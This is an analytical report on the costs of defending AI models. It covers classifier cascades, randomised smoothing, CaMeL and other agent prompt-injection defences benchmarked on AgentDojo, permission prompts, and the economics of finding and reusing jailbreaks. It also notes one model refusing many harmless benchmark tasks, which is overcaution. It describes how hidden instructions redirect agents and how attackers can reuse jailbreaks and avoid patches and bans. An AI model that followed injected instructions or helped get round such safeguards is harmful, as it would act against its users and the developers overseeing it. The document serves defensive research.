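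| Cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Final system with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The last column is based on few cases. Testers found only one serious weakness in the final system and two in the exchange classifier, so the difference could be due to chance.

Anthropic's announcement, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that the refusal rate on harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two rates were measured differently. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals over an unguarded model, about 19 of the 5,000 sampled conversations, and covers only the chemical weapons filter. The 0.05% is the share of queries that the new, broader filter flagged in a month of real traffic, when Anthropic ran it in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5. That share includes any harmful queries the filter correctly flagged.

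The table gives a better comparison, though not a strict one, because the systems guarded different Claude models at different times. Refusals fell from 0.073% of queries with the older design to 0.050% with the final system, a drop of about a third. The exchange classifier had already brought refusals down to 0.038%, and the cascade without a probe refused 0.036%. Adding the probe meant the system needed much less computation, but refusals rose to 0.050%.

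The probe may have caused some of that rise. In Anthropic's tests, it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, although all of them had the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations. In the final system, the Haiku classifier can override the probe, but the probe has slightly more weight. Because wrongful blocks are concentrated in certain subjects, a small rise across all traffic could be a much larger one for chemists and biologists.

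The saving in computing is better supported. The final system's overhead is 3.5% of the older design's. If the older design added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, the new one would add about 0.8%, close to the "roughly 1%" in the announcement. But the announcement's figure is for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, an expensive model, while Anthropic measured the 23.7% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same filter would add a larger percentage to the cost of a cheaper model. Some of the fall from 23.7% to 1% may therefore come from the choice of model, although the relative figures in the table show that most of it comes from the new design.

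### Defences that remain expensive

A cascade saves compute by doing very little work on requests that look harmless. Some other defences do the same large amount of work on every input, whether or not anyone has attacked it.

Randomised smoothing is one such defence, used for image classifiers. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, describe it as a majority vote. The developer makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and takes the most common answer. An attacker's small change to the picture has little effect compared with the noise, so it can change only a limited share of the votes.

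Randomised smoothing can also certify an answer, which means proving that no change below a certain size could alter it. With the usual bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise, that size is:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

R is the limit on the total change to the picture, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixels. σ is the strength of the noise, and p is the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning label. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, and it increases as p approaches 1.

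The developer can't observe p directly and has to estimate it from the votes, which is why certification needs so many copies. Even if all n copies receive the same label, the developer can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.001^(1/n). The certified size then depends on n:

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on p | Certified size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
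| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |

Certifying a single answer against a change of 3σ takes about 5,100 runs of the classifier, and more if any of the votes disagree. If each run cost $0.002, the invented price of a request in the earlier example, one certified answer would cost about $10. The developer could certify a larger change with the same number of runs by adding stronger noise, but that would make the pictures harder to classify.

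The delay need not grow as much as the amount of computation, because the copies are independent and a developer with enough hardware can process them all at once. A developer who wants only the majority answer, without the guarantee, can use far fewer copies.

Input purification tries to remove an attacker's changes before the classifier processes the image. One version uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in steps. Each step runs the network once, so a 50-step purifier would add 50 runs to every classification. Each step depends on the result of the previous one, so extra hardware cannot shorten the wait the way it can for randomised smoothing.

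Arce and colleagues also derive a defence of this kind from probability theory. In its simplest form, it estimates what the incoming picture looked like before the attack by comparing it with every training picture under several versions of the classifier. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and ten versions of the classifier, that would require 500,000 comparisons per answer and keeping all the training images in memory. Because this takes so much computation and memory, they also developed a method that prepares the classifier for uncertain attacks during training. In the earlier formulas, this moves the cost from c, which the developer pays on every request, to the fixed cost F_D.

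### Longer reasoning as a defence

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can give them more computing power to reason for longer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack. They did no adversarial training for the tasks and did not tailor the reasoning to any particular attack. Longer reasoning made the models more robust to a variety of attacks, and in many cases the attacks' success rate approached zero. In some important cases, however, it did not help.

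Longer reasoning adds computing cost and delay, and the developer cannot hide the delay by running the reasoning in parallel with the answer, because the model has to finish reasoning first. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens per second and gives 300-token answers. If its reasoning grows from 500 tokens to 4,000, the complete response takes 86 seconds instead of 16, and the model writes more than five times as many tokens. Applying this to all traffic would cost far more than a 1% filter. However, longer reasoning can also improve answers to difficult questions, so a developer may already be paying for some of it.

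Smaller, openly available models can benefit as well. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) made models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 more robust by controlling how long the models reasoned. But this result depends on hiding the reasoning from the attacker. When the attacker could read the intermediate steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

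A likely reason is that each extra reasoning step is another chance for harmful content to appear. If each step had an independent 0.1% chance of containing harmful content, about 10% of 100-step runs and 63% of 1,000-step runs would contain some. A developer can hide the reasoning, but people who run an open model themselves can read every step.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, and that differences in model size do not explain the pattern. The paper's explanation is that more reasoning helps a model follow its safety instructions when the parts of an attacked input resemble its training data. Training or lightly fine-tuning a model on attacked inputs should therefore increase the protection from each additional unit of reasoning. After this one-time adversarial training, a developer may need less reasoning on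 each request to reach the same robustness.

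## The cost of protecting agents from prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps and can use tools, for example to read email, search the web or make payments. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, to make it act against its user. Wrongly stopping an agent can do more harm than wrongly blocking a chat answer, because the task may be left half done, for example with a hotel booked but no flight. Checking every step also multiplies the tokens an agent uses, and some defences interrupt the user to ask for approval.

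Researchers often use AgentDojo to measure how defenses against prompt injection affect an agent's performance. The benchmark has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, Slack and travel accounts. Researchers run the tasks normally, then again with an attacker's instructions hidden in the data the agent reads. They record how many tasks the agent completes and how many attacks succeed. Both figures are needed because an agent that does nothing would resist every attack but complete no tasks.

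### How CaMeL works

A filter will sometimes fail to recognise malicious text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) recommends restricting the agent instead, so that untrusted material it has read cannot trigger harmful actions. Such an agent can no longer do arbitrary tasks. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), applies this principle using two language models and a program that supervises them.

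Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, illustrates CaMeL with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting. The first model, the planner, receives the request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.

An interpreter then runs the program. To extract the address, it passes the email to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. The planner never receives the email, so instructions hidden in it cannot add a step, such as forwarding the whole inbox.

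Hidden instructions could still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. CaMeL therefore tracks where each piece of data came from and who may read it. The address came from an email, so it counts as untrusted. A rule allows the message to go only to a trusted recipient, but if the address is unknown, the system can ask the user to approve it.

Under this design, the agent cannot add a step to its plan after reading something unexpected, and the rules block some legitimate uses of data along with harmful ones. Someone also has to write and maintain the rules, a limitation that CaMeL's designers acknowledge in a passage Willison quotes.

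### Tasks left unfinished

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o without a defence and found that it completed 83.0% of AgentDojo tasks. The paper cites a published result of 53.6% for GPT-4o with the CaMeL defence. The gap of 29 points is approximate because different research groups measured the two figures.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested newer models. They divided each AgentDojo account among several agents, with another agent assigning the work, and ran CaMeL on each one. They switched off the rules on data flow, so the losses in the table come mainly from fixing the plan in advance.

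| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | With CaMeL | With multi-agent CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% |

CaMeL reduced the attack success rate to 0.5% or less for every model. The few attacks that succeeded did so because one agent included untrusted text in its instructions to another. The multi-agent version, which sends such text separately as data, stopped every attack.

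Fable 5's scores are low partly because it refused many of the harmless tasks. It completed 91.1% of the rest without CaMeL and 84.4% with it.

Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that more capable models tend to lose less performance. However, on a second benchmark, about managing industrial equipment, CaMeL lowered Fable 5's score by 21 points and GPT-4.1's by only 17.

The strongest models also benefited least from CaMeL in this test. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without a defence, so adding CaMeL lowered its task completion by 13 points for no measured benefit. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and in a large public competition, attackers who adapted to their targets found weaknesses in every frontier model tested. The reason to use CaMeL with a model like GPT-5.5 is therefore its guarantee against attacks that the benchmark does not include.

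Most of the unfinished tasks needed an extra step that the agent could discover only by reading something. If a bill's amount turns out to be in another file, an ordinary agent can open that file, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the planner foresaw the possibility. In other cases, an agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, which the fixed program then used. This can be worse than stopping, because the user may get a wrong answer that looks complete.

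The rules on data flow can reduce task completion even more. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. Turning the rules on cut completion from 67% to 37.5% for GPT-5.2 and from 71% to 37.5% for MiMo-v2.5. The margins of error are wide, at around 25 points either way, but the drop was large for both models. In the attacked runs that finished, five of 622 attacks succeeded with the rules off and none of 588 with them on.

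Strict rules make some tasks impossible, such as paying a bill when the payment details come from an untrusted file. Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, lets its planner approve specific uses of untrusted data before the planner has seen any. Randori also rehearses its program in a simulated account, where it can correct mistakes safely. It completed 75% of the tasks with GPT-5.2 and 65% with MiMo-v2.5, about as many as CaMeL did without rules. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Both exploited a task that told the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and both failed when the researchers removed the planner's power to approve uses of untrusted data.

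Developers of rival defences report worse results for CaMeL. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. *MetaPermit* (2026) found that much of CaMeL's protection with the model MiniMax-M2.7 came from runs that also left the user's task unfinished. The model often wrote a valid program that did not complete the task. Rivals have little reason to tune CaMeL as carefully as their own systems, so these results may understate what it can do.

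### Extra tokens and delay

CaMeL uses about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent, according to figures that Bhagwatkar and colleagues cite. By comparison, Anthropic's latest chat classifiers add roughly 1% to computing costs. A developer can offset some of CaMeL's added cost by using a smaller quarantined model, because extracting an address, for example, is easier than planning a task.

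Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, suggest reusing saved plans for common requests and using ordinary code to read fixed-format data. They report that this cut token use and delay by up to half, but only in their company's internal tests.

Other defences use fewer extra tokens. A defence from *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026), which plans in isolation, uses about 1.45 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports that its defence roughly doubled token use with Llama 3.3 70B under attack but barely raised it with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without the defence, more of the attacks had succeeded against Gemini, which spent tokens carrying out the attackers' tasks.

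Planning in advance is harder for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, because the plan has to allow for cookie notices, failed clicks and programs that may already be open. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that these plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches on AgentDojo.

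Their version of CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A related design, Fides, used 29.6 times as many because it sends the planner the full history again at every step. Foerster and colleagues report that CaMeL kept up to 57% of the undefended agents' performance when a task counted as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. With a single attempt on the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 28%.

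### Several defences on one benchmark

Bhagwatkar and colleagues compared defences on AgentDojo using GPT-4o. The CaMeL row gives its published results.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Repeating the user's request | 85.5% | 67.3% | 27.8% |
| Marking untrusted text | 71.7% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
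| Limiting the available tools | 73.1% | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| Injection detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0.0% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |

The sanitizer, Bhagwatkar and colleagues' defence, uses a language model to remove suspicious instructions from the result of each tool call before the agent sees it. It stopped as many attacks as CaMeL and let the agent complete far more tasks, but it depends on a model's judgement and does not guarantee protection. The researchers themselves call the benchmark's attacks weak and developed stronger ones.

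A filter can prevent an agent from completing many tasks and still fail to stop some new attacks. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter called PIGuard cut the share of tasks that DeepSeek-v4-Pro completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. It stopped all the standard attacks, but 8.2% of newly generated ones succeeded.

Attacks also disrupt an undefended agent, so a defence loses fewer completed tasks where attacks are common. Based on the figures in the table, an agent with the sanitizer would complete more tasks than an undefended one if at least 32% of its tasks came under attack. For CaMeL, the break-even point is 87%. Below these rates, a developer has to justify the lost tasks by the harm that the defence prevents.

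### Approval prompts

Another defence is for the agent to ask the user before it acts. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long did this by default for every file change and command. As Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges, users could not start a large task and walk away. Someone who answers 100 prompts a day at five seconds each spends about eight minutes on them. The interruptions may delay the work by more than that, because the agent waits whenever the user is busy elsewhere.

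Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are safe, so this rate alone does not show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which 13.6% of the testers rejected. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so frequent prompts about harmless actions seem to make people less likely to notice a dangerous one.

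An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943 instead of 937. But the testers were not working on their own projects, and may have been less careful than developers whose own work was at risk.

Many users avoid the permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had either used a mode that skips them or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. CaMeL has a similar weakness if its rules often leave decisions to the user.

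A sandbox can replace many permission prompts by confining the agent to an isolated environment where it can do little damage. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as high-maintenance. Someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses a two-stage classifier cascade to approve or block actions, like Anthropic's latest chat filters. It became the default for many users in August 2026. On 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees, the second stage cut the rate of wrongful blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%. But in a separate set of only 52 real cases, it raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

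If 0.4% of such calls are wrongly blocked and the errors are independent, an agent that makes 200 of them has about a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block. Auto mode limits the damage by giving Claude the reason for the block, and Claude can usually find another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode asks the user to step in, or ends the job if no user is present.

Anthropic reports that business customers using auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, though the customers who adopted it may already have been more productive. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

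### Modes that switch off tools

A developer can also remove the tools that an attacker would need. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that does this. OpenAI launched Lockdown Mode for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. It restricts web browsing to stored copies of pages, so an attacker cannot use a live web request to extract private data. It also limits or turns off images in responses, file downloads, live connections to other services, Deep Research (which compiles reports from many sources) and Agent Mode (which carries out tasks on websites).

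Users therefore cannot rely on ChatGPT to check a current price, research a subject on the live web or complete a booking. In return, they get protection that works even when an attack goes unrecognised. It mainly guards against data leaving the conversation, so instructions hidden in a stored page could still make an answer wrong.

OpenAI says that most users do not need Lockdown Mode and recommends it for people at higher risk, such as executives and security teams. Only those who turn it on lose the features. Administrators can allow specific apps or actions within them, which restores some functions but may reopen a route for attackers. For everyone else, OpenAI leaves the riskier features available and labels some of them "Elevated Risk", so users must decide whether the convenience is worth the risk.

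## What an attack costs the attacker

An attacker pays once to find a working attack (F_A in the earlier formulas) and again each time they use it (a). For language models there are two further costs. A jailbroken model may give worse answers, and the developer may ban the attacker's account or close the gap. One formula covers all four:

Attacker's gain = n × (q × v − a) − F_A

Here v is what an answer from an unguarded model is worth to the attacker, q is the share of that value left in a jailbroken answer, and n is the number of times the attacker can use the attack before the developer stops it. Attacking is nearly free only if F_A and a are close to zero and q is close to 1.

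### Finding a jailbreak

Anthropic offered a bounty of up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that could get past its prototype filter and draw detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. But they averaged only about 16 hours each, and the prototype was too strict for ordinary use.

In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to try to get a filtered version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four people then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid them a total of $55,000. The test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was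 detailed enough. A real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week, even as people found ways through it.

For its later filters, Anthropic offered up to $35,000 and asked successful testers how long they had worked:

| System | Jailbreaks timed | Time to find |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 4 that worked on all eight questions | 27 hours on average |
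| Exchange classifier | 1 that worked on all eight | 100 hours |
| Cascade without a probe | 5 that worked on at least six | 33 hours on average |
| Final system with a probe | 1 that worked on at least six | 30 hours |

These times leave out everyone who failed. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness, and that total is about 58 times the 30 hours the successful tester spent. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, the successful tester's work would cost $3,000, but an attacker who also had to pay for the failures would spend about $174,000. Because this estimate is based on only one success, the true average could be much higher or lower.

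The bounties also did not attract every capable attacker. No bounty participant found a jailbreak that worked against the cascade on all eight questions, but Anthropic acknowledges that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade. These experts needed substantial effort and automated tools.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures how long its own experts take to jailbreak them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier system. The experts had to develop a new jailbreak for the later one, which took more than seven hours. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

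Such protection is often narrow. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the leader of the institute's red team (the staff who play the attacker), describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harmful request.

In 2026, the institute tested whether OpenAI's models could be jailbroken to help with cyberattacks. Its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for the next model in every round of testing, often within hours.

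These times probably understate the effort an outsider would need. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave the institute the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of its safety monitor and immediate feedback on what the classifiers had flagged. In earlier joint work on biological misuse, OpenAI also switched off some of its safeguards and enforcement so testers could examine parts of the system separately. The hours also exclude the years the experts spent developing their skills.

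Automation may reduce the need for such experts. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### The price in dollars

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, estimates the cost of finding a jailbreak by automated search. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a toolkit that combines known jailbreak techniques and tries them on each model. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). The same search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI infers that finding one this way would cost more than $14,200.

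Expert guidance made the search for universal jailbreaks much more productive. On Grok 4.5, 1,000 randomly assembled attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks, while 500 attacks assembled with expert guidance produced 385.

Some attackers could spend less than $14,200. The UK institute's experts broke GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in hours, and even at $500 an hour, ten hours of work would cost $5,000. The two results are compatible because the experts had inside information and could invent new attacks, whereas FAR.AI recombined known ones. Before launching the model, OpenAI also worked to fix the specific jailbreaks the institute had reported. FAR.AI's prices are for an attacker who already has its toolkit, so they exclude the cost of building one.

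Developers can make an attack more expensive by searching for jailbreaks first. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU hours looking for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, which would cost about $1 million at an assumed $1.50 an hour. An attacker then has to find a jailbreak that the search missed, as the institute did.

### What a jailbroken answer is worth

Some jailbreaks make a model much less capable. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly under normal conditions, 49% under one attack designed to get past the older filters and 32.3% under another. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The first attack removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about 85%.

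The loss of accuracy matters more for work with many steps. Suppose a project needs five correct answers in a row and the attacker cannot tell which are wrong. At 74.2% accuracy, all five would be right 22% of the time, compared with 2.8% at 49% accuracy and 0.35% at 32.3%. An attacker with enough expertise to spot the mistakes would lose less, but would also need the model less.

Jailbreaking a model can make its answers less accurate, a loss that Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) called the "jailbreak tax" in their paper of that name. The quality of bomb instructions is hard to judge, so they trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and then jailbroke the models. Accuracy fell by as much as 92%, but the loss varied widely between jailbreaks, even among those that got past the refusals equally often.

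In later tests, some jailbreaks caused almost no loss in the quality of the model's output. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the forbidden information it extracts with universal jailbreaks is about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would provide. OpenAI tested the best universal jailbreak from its automated search on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The UK institute's jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 also seemed not to reduce its performance on public tests of offensive hacking.

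The results differ partly because the testers chose different attacks. Anthropic measured two examples that had evaded its older filters, while OpenAI measured the best jailbreak from a very large search. An attacker can therefore avoid much of the quality loss by searching longer, which raises F_A. Anthropic's discovery times leave out some of this extra searching, because Anthropic counted an answer as a success if it met half as many of the grading criteria as an unguarded model's answer. The answers from a jailbreak that took 30 hours to find may still omit much of what the attacker needs.

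### Spreading the search over many uses

If a jailbreak keeps working, the cost of finding it shrinks with every use. The table divides both the successful tester's 30 hours and the 1,736 hours that all testers spent on Anthropic's final system:

| Number of uses | Search time per use, from 30 hours | Search time per use, from 1,736 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 hours | 1,736 hours |
| 100 | 18 minutes | 17.4 hours |
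| 10,000 | 10.8 seconds | 10.4 minutes |

For a fraudster with 10,000 messages to write, even the failed searches add only about ten minutes to each.

OpenAI expects a serious cyberattack to take an AI agent dozens to hundreds of turns, so 100 uses of a jailbreak might amount to one attempted break-in. The jailbreak also has to keep working throughout. If it had an independent 99% chance of working on each turn, only 13% of 200-turn attacks would finish without being blocked. OpenAI worries most about universal jailbreaks because an attacker who needed a new jailbreak at each turn would spend far more and get worse results.

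Attackers also have to retry more often against a more robust model. OpenAI reports that, on its cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. If each try were independent, an attacker would need about 12 tries per success with Astra and 2.4 with Sol. Each try costs a fraction of a cent, so the extra tries add little expense, but each failed request gives the developer another chance to notice the attacker.

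### Patches and bans

Suppose an attacker spends 30 hours finding a jailbreak and uses it ten times a day until the developer patches it after 30 days. The attacker gets 300 uses, so the search time averages six minutes per use. At this rate, reaching 10,000 uses would take 34 jailbreaks and 1,020 hours of searching. An attacker who wanted only one answer would get it on the first day of use, so the patch would not affect them.

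How much patching helps the defender depends on how different each new jailbreak has to be from the last. If the attacker could adapt the old one in three hours after each patch, 10,000 uses would take 129 hours of searching instead of 1,020, or about 46 seconds per use. Before OpenAI added protections to GPT-5.6, the model completed 10% of CyberGym tasks with the jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search, despite its existing safeguards, and afterwards it completed none. OpenAI also worked to fix the jailbreaks that the UK institute reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones, so quick adaptation is a realistic concern.

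Developers can patch only the jailbreaks they know about. The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* reports that some people share new jailbreaks online while others hoard them. The next attacker can find a shared jailbreak with almost no effort, but the developer can find it too. A private one may keep working longer, though heavy use makes it easier to notice.

Account bans make a jailbreak slower to use repeatedly. OpenAI's automated systems look for patterns across an account's conversations, and the company may then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, or suspend or ban it. If an attacker spends 30 hours finding a jailbreak and uses it 10,000 times, the search takes 10.8 seconds per use. If each account survives 50 harmful requests and takes half an hour to replace, the attacker would also go through 200 accounts and spend 100 hours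 replacing them, which adds 36 seconds per use. Someone who needed only five answers would probably never lose an account after finding the jailbreak.

Bans can still affect that person during the search. Anthropic's count of attempts on its filters includes only testers who had more than 5% of their requests blocked. The roughly 198,000 attempts on the final system must therefore have led to at least 9,900 blocks, and the testers found one serious weakness. If Anthropic had banned each account after 50 blocks, the testers would have gone through about 200 accounts. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company flags as high risk. The search then gets harder as it goes on, unless the attacker switches to a new account.

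None of the published search times fully reflect these obstacles, because testers were allowed to keep trying. They are better estimates of the technical work than of the total effort a criminal would need.

### The attacker's alternatives

An attacker will not pay more for a jailbreak than it adds to what they could get elsewhere. If they can use another model, the ceiling is:

Highest search cost worth paying = value from the guarded model − value from the alternative + cost of the alternative

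Each value is for the whole planned attack, after subtracting running costs and any loss of quality. Suppose a criminal could make $10,000 with the best-guarded model, or $8,000 with a weaker one that costs $58 to jailbreak. Jailbreaking the better model is then worth at most $2,058, which is the $2,000 difference plus the $58 saved. If the jailbreak made the better model's help 10% less valuable, the limit would fall to $1,058. A defence that raised the search cost to $14,200 would therefore send this attacker to the weaker model, where they would still make $7,942 after paying for the jailbreak.

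Anthropic uses similar reasoning in a draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. The scale rates how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been dangerous then. Today every security scanner detects the flaw, so the same output would give an attacker nothing new and the jailbreak would get the lowest rating.

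Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often limit how much it is worth spending to break a closed model. An attacker can cheaply remove a downloaded model's trained refusals and switch off any separate filter, and the developer can't ban that user or patch the copy. The UK AI Security Institute cites outside estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months. A jailbreak that gives access to a rare ability may therefore lose most of its high initial value within a year of the model's release. The institute argues that strong safeguards can still give people time to prepare before dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available.

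Attackers would be willing to spend the most on abilities that no other available model has. The limit on their spending is hard to estimate in dollars when they want to cause harm rather than make money.

### Which part of the claim holds

Even a thorough search for an attack on an image classifier takes little computation, and an undefended model almost always fails. Altering the image does not make it less useful to the attacker, who only wants a wrong label. Attackers with a copy of the model, or a good substitute, can search on their own hardware, where the developer cannot see their failed attempts.

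A strong defence makes an attack less reliable but adds little to the effort of trying it. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies about three-quarters of attacked images correctly, so an attacker who needs one particular image misclassified will usually fail, and repeating the search would probably add little. An attacker who can use any image would need to try only about four to get one misclassified. The claim that attacks take almost no effort therefore holds only for an attacker who can choose the image.

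The cost of attacking a language model depends on its safeguards and on how many times the attack is used. On a weakly guarded model, or in a domain that the developer has not protected well, a jailbreak takes minutes of expert time or less than $300, and repeating it adds almost nothing until the developer intervenes. In the best-protected domains, an expert with inside access needs several hours to find one. Bounty participants without that access together spent more than a thousand hours for each serious weakness they found in Anthropic's final system. Most people who might try to break such a system would therefore need a lot of time to find an attack, though a few specialists probably would not.

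Once an attacker has found a jailbreak, reusing it takes little effort, even on a well-guarded model, until the developer patches it or bans the attacker's accounts. Patches and bans therefore hinder a fraudster, who needs to reuse the jailbreak many times, far more than someone who wants a few dangerous answers. To stop the second kind of attacker, the defence has to work while they are still searching for a jailbreak.

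## How much defence is worth its cost to a developer

A defence is worth adopting if the harm it prevents outweighs its total cost. Developers can make this comparison with two simple rules, one for choosing between a robust classifier and an ordinary one, and one for deciding when a filter should block a request. Both rules depend on numbers that a developer can only estimate, such as how often attacks occur.

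### Choosing between a robust and an ordinary classifier

Suppose attackers alter a share q of the images a classifier receives, and an ordinary classifier gets every altered image wrong. A robust classifier gets a share R of them right, but its clean accuracy is lower by G. For each image received, it avoids qR errors on altered images and makes (1 − q)G extra errors on ordinary ones. If all errors cost the same, the robust classifier is better when qR is greater than (1 − q)G, which means:

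q > G / (G + R)

On the main CIFAR-10 track in Bunzel's comparison, defended models were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate than similar ordinary models on clean images, and they classified 53.44% of attacked images correctly. If an ordinary model misclassifies every attacked image, the two make the same number of errors when attackers alter 7.59 / (7.59 + 53.44), or about 12%, of the images. If attackers altered 5% of 10,000 images, the defended model would avoid 267 errors on attacked images and make 721 more on clean ones. If they altered 20%, it would avoid 1,069 and make 607 more.

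An error that an attacker causes may do much more damage than an ordinary one. If it costs k times as much, the rule becomes:

q > G / (G + kR)

The table applies both versions to the averages for all four tracks.

| Track | G (points) | R (%) | Break-even share, equal costs | Break-even share, attacked errors cost 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, up to 8 levels per pixel | 7.59 | 53.44 | 12.4% | 0.14% |
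| CIFAR-10, limit on the total change | 3.50 | 76.36 | 4.4% | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-100, up to 8 levels per pixel | 17.47 | 32.12 | 35.2% | 0.54% |
| ImageNet, up to 4 levels per pixel | 8.52 | 46.69 | 15.4% | 0.18% |

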